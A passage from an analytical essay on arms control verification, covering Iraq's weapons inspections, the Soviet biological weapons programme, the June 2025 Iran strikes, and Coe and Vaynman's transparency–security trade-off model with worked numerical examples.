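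After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The tubes were for rockets. Before the war, the UN had found one real violation, a missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq was destroying those missiles when the inspectors left in March 2003.

The group could not prove everything either, even though it worked in an occupied country with the former leaders in custody. Iraq had declared 157 aerial bombs filled with biological agents. The group established that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, so fragments of up to 25 might have remained undiscovered. It also concluded that Saddam had intended to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan. Iraq could probably have been making large quantities of mustard gas within three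 to six months. A perfect inspection in 2002 would have found almost no forbidden weapons, but Washington might still have worried about what weapons Iraq would have by 2005.

### Why did Iraq look guilty?

Saddam had little left to hide by the late 1990s, yet his officials kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. One explanation, which Lake shares, is that he wanted to keep others guessing. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told American senators that this deliberate ambiguity was meant chiefly to deter Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had weapons of mass destruction.

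The officers' ignorance is weak evidence that Iraq was trying to frighten Iran, because a secretive dictator might have kept information from his officers anyway. Iraq was also officially denying that it had the weapons, which makes the theory less likely. Pauly had access to records captured by the invading forces, including recordings of Saddam's meetings, and found no new evidence for the theory. He thinks Iraq did not want to admit the extent of its past programmes to the governments that were punishing it.

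In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) emphasise Saddam's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On the captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest requests would endanger the regime.

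This explains the obstruction of the late 1990s well, but not the false declarations of 1991. Pauly's account of those is more convincing. Iraqi leaders feared that each new admission would anger Washington and embarrass the governments that defended Iraq at the UN. They also came to doubt that honesty would be rewarded. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had "given them everything" and received nothing in return. He was still hiding a good deal then, but by 1998 he had better grounds for complaint, because the Clinton administration had made it known that sanctions would remain as long as he was in power.

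Iraq by then faced the dilemma that gives Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) its title. New revelations made it less likely that sanctions would end, and so did continued denial. Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to comply. Some still behaved as though they had something to hide after his order of August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's introduction to a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. Pauly adds that subordinates feared angering an unpredictable ruler even when he had authorised a disclosure.

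Some attempts to comply even strengthened the case against Iraq. In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the United Nations an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove references to nerve agents. Powell called this proof of concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study of captured records later concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, which was part of Iraq's effort to cooperate.

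None of this explains why Saddam risked a war he was bound to lose. Schram (2020) suggests in *When Deterrence Fails* that the four days of bombing in 1998 misled him. They showed that the United States could punish Iraq with little effort, so he came to expect more limited strikes and thought an invasion less likely.

American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts noted that Saddam might be protecting himself. The CIA reviewed its own performance in 2006 and blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the review. The analysts seem to have assumed that an innocent state would hardly ever refuse, but a ruler who expected inspectors to help his assassins was likely to refuse whether or not he had weapons.

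The intelligence agencies came close to assuming the worst, but historians dispute whether this caused the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. One holds that the administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, better proof of disarmament might have made the invasion harder to justify without removing the motive for it. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the intelligence, but this does not show why Bush chose war.

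### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning them. The convention had no inspection system. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

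Western governments suspected some of this but missed most of it. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some respected American scientists found this plausible, since anthrax does spread through meat, and outsiders could not examine the site. Western intelligence learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the violation in 1992.

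The Soviets may also have assumed the worst about the Americans. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the American renunciation was a trick and that a secret programme continued. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. He saw buildings that had been out of use for years and changed his mind. By his account, his superiors still wanted the trip to produce evidence of an American programme.

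It is hard to know how much this belief mattered. Alibek wrote after he had moved to the United States, and people who spent their careers making illegal weapons have a motive to say they thought the other side was doing the same. Officials could also have encouraged the belief to keep scientists working, whether or not they held it themselves. What employees believed in the 1980s is also poor evidence of why the leadership expanded the programme in the early 1970s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas attribute much of the expansion to ambitious scientists, who persuaded the leadership that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that new genetic techniques had military uses.

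The United States may itself have encouraged Moscow's suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. If he is right, Moscow had planted evidence of American cheating, as well as a lack of proof of compliance. But nobody has shown that the reports changed a Soviet decision, and the Soviet programme was decades older than the deception and might well have grown without it.

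The Soviet programme is thus a strong example of a state cheating under an agreement that nobody could check, but much weaker evidence that the cheaters were afraid because they lacked proof of others' compliance.

### Britain and the German battleships

Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany also relied on trust, because British officials had already concluded that large warships needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. Coe and Vaynman report that the British government recognised in 1932 that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but thought these hardly mattered because "large excess would be readily detected".

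British naval intelligence was too optimistic about the size of Germany's battleships. It accepted Germany's declaration that *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* would each displace 35,000 tons, the limit in force when Germany ordered them, but *Bismarck* displaced about 41,000, some 17% more. The British were right, however, about how many battleships Germany was building. When Hitler renounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in April 1939, the German surface fleet was still well below the 35% of British strength that the agreement allowed. Britain's greater mistake was political. It took Hitler's signature as a sign that his aims were limited, and measuring German ships could not have corrected that mistake.

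### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors knew a good deal about Iran's nuclear program before the fighting started. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. By the agency's measure, this was enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. No other country without nuclear weapons was making such material, and Iran had never satisfactorily explained the nuclear traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

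Iran's intentions for the uranium were far less clear. In March, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but President Donald Trump later said that the director was wrong. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in June that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel argued that it could not wait and attacked on 13 June. American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

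By the threshold rule, the decision to attack does not show whether Israeli and American leaders thought an Iranian bomb likely or only disastrous.

The strikes damaged the enrichment plants and left inspectors knowing little about the uranium. In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the three bombed sites. In November, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the stock, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last measurements. Its standards call for checking such material every month, but it had not done so for five months. It could not say how much uranium had survived or where it was.

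The size of Iran's uranium stockpile was worrying before the attack, and afterwards it was unknown. Iran had a reason to keep inspectors away whether or not it was building a bomb, because anyone who learned where the uranium was could help an enemy target it. The bombing of Osirak in 1981 drove Iraq's nuclear programme out of sight, and outsiders then underestimated it for a decade. But Iraq's experience after 1998 shows that a state which shuts out inspectors does not necessarily have something to hide.

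### Hostility or missing proof?

These cases cannot show how often governments assume the worst. They are well known because they ended in a war, a lethal accident or a humiliating surprise. Governments don't appoint commissions to study cases in which they doubted a partner and were right to do nothing.

A less dramatic case gives a different impression. In December 1987, the same year it made twelve accusations against the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration signed a new treaty with Moscow to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The administration distrusted the Soviet leadership and could prove very little, but it still preferred a treaty it could check to no treaty. Its doubts led it to insist on inspections, which Moscow accepted.

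The timing of events makes it impossible to tell whether hostility, more than missing proof, made Washington so certain about Iraq. The United States underestimated Iraq's weapons in the 1980s, when it favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, and eventually overestimated them after the invasion of Kuwait made the two countries enemies in 1990. But Washington discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme only months after the invasion, so either the new hostility or the discovery could have made analysts more suspicious.

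According to the WMD Commission, other major intelligence services also thought that Iraq had forbidden weapons. This is some evidence that the belief did not depend on American hostility in particular, and that Iraq's record of deception could lead quite different governments to the same mistake. But France and Russia opposed the invasion and wanted inspections to continue. Hostility may therefore have influenced what governments did about their suspicions more than the suspicions themselves.

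Without proof of compliance, a government's suspicion depends on how hostile or trusting it already is. Lack of information allowed the United States to overlook a real nuclear programme in Iraq in 1990 and to believe in one that did not exist in 2002.

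## Why do states not simply open up to inspection?

Inspectors could have watched every suspect building in Iraq around the clock for far less than the 2003 war cost. Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is so rare, because a state that is complying can dispel the fear by letting the other side inspect. Arms control would also save both sides money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of everything it produced.

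Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist inspection because the access that shows compliance also reveals secrets a rival can exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how the base is laid out, how well it is defended and what else is kept there, all of which would help an attacker.

Their model has two states, a suspect that could arm in secret and an observer that wants to prevent it. In each period, the observer either takes a costly step against the suspect, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or proposes a way to divide whatever the two are disputing. The suspect decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the proposal. If it accepts, it can then try to arm, which costs money and succeeds only some of the time. The observer may not notice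 a failed attempt, but it always learns of a successful one because the suspect wants to bargain with its new weapons.

If the two states make no deal, the suspected state arms itself and keeps monitors out because they would leave it weaker in a war, not because it wants to hide the arming, which both sides expect anyway. A state with nothing to hide can have the same motive, as Iraq did. Offers of inspection can be as misleading as refusals. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

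### Deals that need no inspectors

In a closed deal, the observer relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning spies and national technical means. In an open deal, the suspect also cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. Either way, the suspect promises not to arm in return for better terms in the dispute. It loses those terms if the observer finds out that it has tried to arm.

A closed deal is possible if

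δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The left side is what the suspect can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the observer detects an attempt that has not succeeded | to be found |
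| S | What the deal saves the two sides together, and so the most the observer can offer as a reward | 2 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| W | What the suspect can expect once it has armed | 12 |
| V | What the suspect can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed | 2 |

Suppose a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success. The suspect's expected gain is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, minus the cost of 0.1, or 0.85. The expected loss equals this gain if the suspect has about a 45% chance of losing the reward. The suspect loses the reward whenever it succeeds, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so the observer must detect about 39% of failed attempts to make up the rest.

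If the chance of success is 20%, the expected gain rises to 1.8 and the observer must detect about 93%. In Harold Brown's 1979 terms, the observer now needs "high" confidence where "low" was enough before, only because the suspect can arm twice as fast.

The share of attempts that monitoring must detect also depends on how much the hidden weapons would matter. If arming were worth 5 to the suspect instead of 10, with a 10% chance of success, detecting 11% of attempts would be enough. Coe and Vaynman infer that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference.

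They also claim that if monitoring exposed no secrets, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was. This depends on their assumption that periods are short, so a suspect is unlikely to finish arming between observations. In the example, if the chance of finishing in a given period is above 21%, even certain detection is not enough, because the weapons are too likely to be ready before the observer can respond. Access can therefore solve the problem only if inspectors would see a violation early enough for the observer to respond.

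### How much openness is too much?

When unilateral monitoring falls short, inspectors can raise the chance of detecting a violation. But what they learn would also help the observer in a war, and the observer cannot credibly promise not to use it. If the suspect opens up too far, the observer does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The suspect can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

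An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the observer could expect from a war against a suspect that is open to inspection. The left side adds what the observer could get by breaking the deal and attacking to what the suspect could get by breaking it, expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 is the current period's benefits, which the two have already divided. The right side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in the future, which is 20 in the example. If the two alternatives are together worth more than 20, no division of the 20 can satisfy both parties.

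Suppose the observer's expected payoff from a war against a closed suspect is 16. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success, inspections can raise that payoff to at most 17.1 before the deal fails. If the chance is 20%, the limit is only 16.1. The higher chance makes expelling the inspectors and arming a better option for the suspect, so the suspect needs a larger share to stay in the deal, and the observer has less reason not to attack.

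To see when the two conditions conflict, suppose that unilateral monitoring detects 20% of attempts and that inspections can raise that rate. Each increase of 10 percentage points also exposes secrets, which shifts part of the expected value of a war from the suspect to the observer.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds | Shift per 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Most the suspect can safely allow | Deal possible? |
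|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 39% | no limit | yes |
| 10% | 0.2 | 41% | 75% | yes |
| 10% | 0.6 | 48% | 38% | no |
| 20% | none | 93% | no limit | yes |
| 20% | 0.2 | over 100% | 25% | no |

In the third row, the observer needs to detect 48% of attempts, but the suspect cannot safely allow more than 38%. A deal would leave both better off, but any inspections strong enough to deter cheating would also tempt the observer to attack. The required detection rate rises with exposure because an observer that expects to do better in a war will offer a smaller reward for compliance.

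Coe and Vaynman similarly find that when both states can arm and inspect each other, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal. They also add a step to Debs and Monteiro's theory, in which poor information leads to preventive war, by explaining why information stays poor. The weaker state cannot trust the stronger one with better information.

### Warships, armies and missiles

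Besides Iraq, Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the years between the world wars and on the Cold War. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without inspections. Britain and France both thought a country could hardly build such ships unnoticed. The treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned the limits after political changes at home that better monitoring would not have prevented.

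The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that the system had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces.

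Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing this. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

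Much of this evidence comes from confidential government papers, so the concerns it records are unlikely to be excuses made up for the public. But Britain worried about losing a friendly state's trust as well as about helping an enemy, so the trade-off involves more than protecting targets and military plans.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union rejected many inspection proposals as espionage. Yet in 1959 it accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where its military secrets were not at risk, so it did not object to inspections as such. The United States also worried about its secrets. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

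In 1964, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. In private, American officials did not want the inspections either, partly because they might reveal warhead designs. Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, which limited similar forces without inspections. By then, American officials believed that satellites could verify compliance. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited the launchers.

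Between 1964 and 1972, satellites improved and the Soviet Union largely caught up in weapons. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in its inferiority. Either change could explain why Moscow signed in 1972, but only the limits of satellite monitoring explain well why the agreement covered launchers and not missiles.

The two rounds of talks that led to the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) offer the best comparison, because they involved the same countries and weapons. The missiles were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night to avoid satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and Moscow refused. Later, as agreement came closer, American officials began to worry that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology and radar. Some called the idea the "Fruit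 Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to inspection. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides agreed on less access, including permanent monitoring at the gate of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers devised a scanner that used a type of X-ray to measure the second stage through the closed canister. This measurement distinguished the two missiles without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet officials watched the device closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

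The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the politicians outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

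According to Coe and Vaynman, the three arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. The figure measures how large these arms races were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused or how much an agreement would have saved. They chose the three for their variety, not at random, so the trade-off could be more or less common elsewhere.

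### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

Other researchers think the main obstacle is political. The SIPRI book on verification argues that monitoring technology has solved many problems but that "the most serious problems remain the political ones". Unlike technical solutions, which last, political relations can turn hostile almost overnight. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, similarly criticises treating arms control as mainly technical, because doing so neglects the quality of relations between the leading powers.

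Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over arms control are largely about how tempted the other side would be to cheat and how likely it would be to get caught. If inspections exposed no secrets, both governments could accept as many as their most sceptical factions wanted. On this view, domestic politics is an obstacle only because the inspections that would satisfy one country's hawks are too dangerous for the other.

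This is a good answer to sceptics who would support an agreement if they were sure it would work, but not to people who benefit from having no agreement. Coe and Vaynman treat each government as a single actor that accepts any bargain that leaves it better off, but the Soviet generals who feared embarrassment had their own reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not inspections would have harmed the country. Moscow accepted inspections partly because the scanner exposed less, and partly because Gorbachev's government stopped treating the army's embarrassment as a threat to national security. The INF case therefore also supports the political account.

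Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval in one country can make agreement more likely by making its rivals less sure what it will do. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a change in the rival's leadership lowers this to 50%, an agreement with intensive monitoring may be worth the risk. Friendly states that have relied on an informal understanding may also write it down and add light monitoring if they become less sure of each other.

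Vaynman uses the INF treaty as an example. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped make the treaty possible, because each side had previously been confident that the other was hostile. Uncertainty about a rival can therefore reduce distrust as well as increase it, depending on what a government believed before.

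Vaynman's two explanations are compatible, because uncertainty can give governments a reason to negotiate while the trade-off determines whether they can accept the monitoring they need. But the INF treaty fits both, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more. Although arms control is rare, she counts about 225 agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

### Better sensors can also mean better spying

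Better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) finds that better satellites usually help, because states already use them to watch each other, so a treaty that relies on them exposes nothing new. But a better sensor inside a country's borders can worsen the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets. A drone could show inspectors more than they would see on foot, but it might also stray from its route or record more than the agreement allows. To prove that it had done neither, the inspecting state would have to reveal how the drone works.

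In her view, tools should be judged by "demonstrable control", meaning that the two sides can limit what a tool collects and the host can check that it stayed within the limit. A fixed camera does well because the parties can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. A human inspector does worse because the host can confiscate his notes but cannot check what he remembers. Older equipment may therefore be more acceptable than the best available, because both sides know what it can do.

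The same fear has affected the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly over each other's territory with agreed cameras and other sensors. The United States left in 2020, and one argument in the political debate was that Russia had used the flights to gather intelligence on critical American infrastructure.

Advances in AI create a further problem, because software can find patterns in information that looks harmless. Daley considers an agreement under which companies report how they use their AI chips. A rival might work out from a series of short reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are, especially if it also had satellite images and data on power use. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software. A government that feared this would share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead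 the other side to ask for more access. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

### How to limit what inspectors learn

One solution is managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing an inspection at another member's request can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns another way.

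The convention also lets the host ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors pick five at random. If a violation occupies one building, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If it occupies four, they have a 72% chance of entering at least one of them. Partial access therefore works best against large violations that are hard to fit into a small space, as long as the inspectors recognise what they find.

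Managed access can make an otherwise impossible deal workable. In the example with a 10% chance of secret arming, reducing the shift per 10 points of detection from 0.6 to 0.2 would be enough. This assumes that the restrictions do not also help a cheat. A cloth that hides the design of a lawful machine could also hide an illegal one, and inspectors cannot rely on the host's promise that the machine is lawful, because that is what they are there to check.

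Exposure also depends on how often inspectors visit. In Daley's proposed AI agreement, a joint body would routinely check records of chip use, but would request managed access to a site only when the evidence suggested a violation. This would protect more secrets, but the body would have to rely on the records to decide when to request access.

Another option is to inspect the less secret parts of a programme. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but, as Coe and Vaynman point out, no easy access to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for nuclear weapons. Critics called this a loophole, but inspecting the bases could have revealed useful targets to the United States, so Iran might not have signed a stricter deal.

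Governments can also leave inspections to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) suggests organisations such as the IAEA, but notes that both sides must trust the inspectors to find violations and to keep secrets. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how a government can lose that trust. Cryptographic methods could reduce the need to trust inspectors by confirming a claim without revealing the information behind it.

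The host still has to believe that the equipment does only what the inspecting state claims. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman recommends that rivals develop monitoring tools together from the start, as American and Soviet experts sometimes did during the Cold War. Each side would then know what the tools could record. But many of the underlying methods, such as software for analysing images, also have military uses, so building the tools together could reveal secrets.

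## Which technologies are hardest to verify?

Many military drones look just like civilian ones, whereas a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, yet governments have managed to limit some weapons and failed to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace part of the difference to two properties of the technology itself. They argue that technology makes an agreement easier or harder, all else equal, but do not claim that it decides the outcome.

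Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. When the two are hard to tell apart, a state can disguise banned military work as civilian, so the other side needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets monitoring can expose. For example, an inspector might visit a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones. The visit could also reveal weak points in the country's other military drones, show which factories to bomb in a war, and give away the design of a valuable power system.

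Both properties fit into Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency–security trade-off. Distinguishability affects how many violations a state can detect with its own satellites and spies. Integration affects how much the inspected state must reveal for each further gain in detection. High integration makes it more likely that inspections would reveal too much for a deal to be possible, as in the earlier example.

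Distinguishability depends on physical features such as size, on whether factories make the civilian and military versions with the same equipment, on where armed forces put their weapons, and on how fast a state could convert civilian equipment. Slow conversion gives others time to notice a breakout. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and on its cost, because cheap technology spreads.

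### Testing the argument

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Five changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. For each episode, they judged how distinguishable and integrated the technology was, then examined whether fears of cheating or exposure had shaped any negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
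|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, including silo-based missiles. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology such as uranium enrichment. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intensive inspections | 5 episodes, including biotechnology since 1953. One agreement, without inspections |

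They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because states need intrusive inspections for the technologies in it but cannot risk allowing them. For technologies in the top right corner, governments often relied on their own intelligence, as they did for the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. When they used inspectors, they restricted them. After the Korean War, for instance, inspection teams could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

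The most useful evidence comes from technologies that became easier or harder to verify over time. In 1962, American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space-launch facilities were, but reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The missile freeze that Washington proposed in 1964 therefore called for inspections of civilian space facilities as well as military ones. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides signed SALT I.

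Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to changes in the rockets rather than to better satellites. But in the same few years satellites also improved and the Soviet arsenal grew, so it is impossible to tell from the missile case alone how much each change mattered.

Limits on military uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to verify. In 1966, an American report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult" to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has no verification provisions. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services.

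The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans said the Shuttle would never attack satellites, but struggled to find a way to prove this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

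The administration that published that report had ambitious plans for missile defence, so it may have overstated the difficulty. The earlier talks are stronger evidence, because hostility between the two governments cannot easily explain why they signed SALT II, which limited missiles, in June 1979 but made little progress on satellites.

Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Motor vehicles are one of the five episodes in the dead zone, but it is hard to see why governments would have wanted a treaty on them. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. On that reading, either no treaty or a weak one would support the theory.

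### Uranium enrichment

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Satellites may find the plant, but they cannot show what happens inside. An American official made this point in 1967 while arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not work in many countries without inspections. The treaty lets members without nuclear weapons produce nuclear material if the IAEA can check how they use it.

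Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted this unusual degree of access because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept apart from everything else. A complete tour of a country's civilian reactors would reveal very little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider danger to national security. They also recognised that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

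The argument is weaker when a rival wants to destroy the nuclear plants themselves. Vaynman and Volpe concede that inspection data could help an enemy target the plants, but consider the risk modest. After the June 2025 strikes on plants the IAEA had been inspecting, a government in Iran's position has good reason to think the risk is greater, whether or not the inspectors' findings helped the attackers.

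Inspectors at an enrichment plant can at least weigh the uranium and take samples. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. One of their examples is a neutron detector that inspectors used under the INF treaty to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25 missiles by their warheads.

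### Why has biology gone without inspectors?

Biological agents are microscopic, and the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Medicine and farming routinely use the same methods as weapons work. This overlap helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system largely because the governments that negotiated it did not think one was worth holding out for. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and its draft treaty provided for UN investigations of alleged attacks. The Soviet Union opposed international inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons, which the Nixon administration thought added little to a nuclear arsenal, so it gave up little by accepting an unverified ban. The final text allows a member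 that suspects a violation to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1995, the members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations on request. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The United States argued that the measures would not make anyone more confident that others were complying, and would endanger its biological defence work and companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe these same two problems.

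The American objection had some merit, because a clean report from weak inspections removes very little suspicion. But even weak inspections can find a violation, and a cheat would have had to consider that risk.

The comparison between chemistry and biology is awkward for Vaynman and Volpe. They say that specialised military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that both civilian industries are part of many sectors of the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as having few uses, because its military role is narrow, and place modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspections, though chemical companies pressed governments to limit them to protect their secrets. If knowing that the biological weapons treaty had failed influenced how the researchers classified biology, the match between their theory and history is less impressive.

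The difference may have more to do with quantity. An army that wants to fight with nerve gas needs tonnes of it, along with large factories and stores, but a state can maintain a biological weapons programme with small samples and grow the rest later.

The convention now has 189 parties and still no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how the system would work. Software might detect suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but only in data that somebody has collected. Governments would still have to decide what their laboratories should disclose, the question that divided them in 2001.

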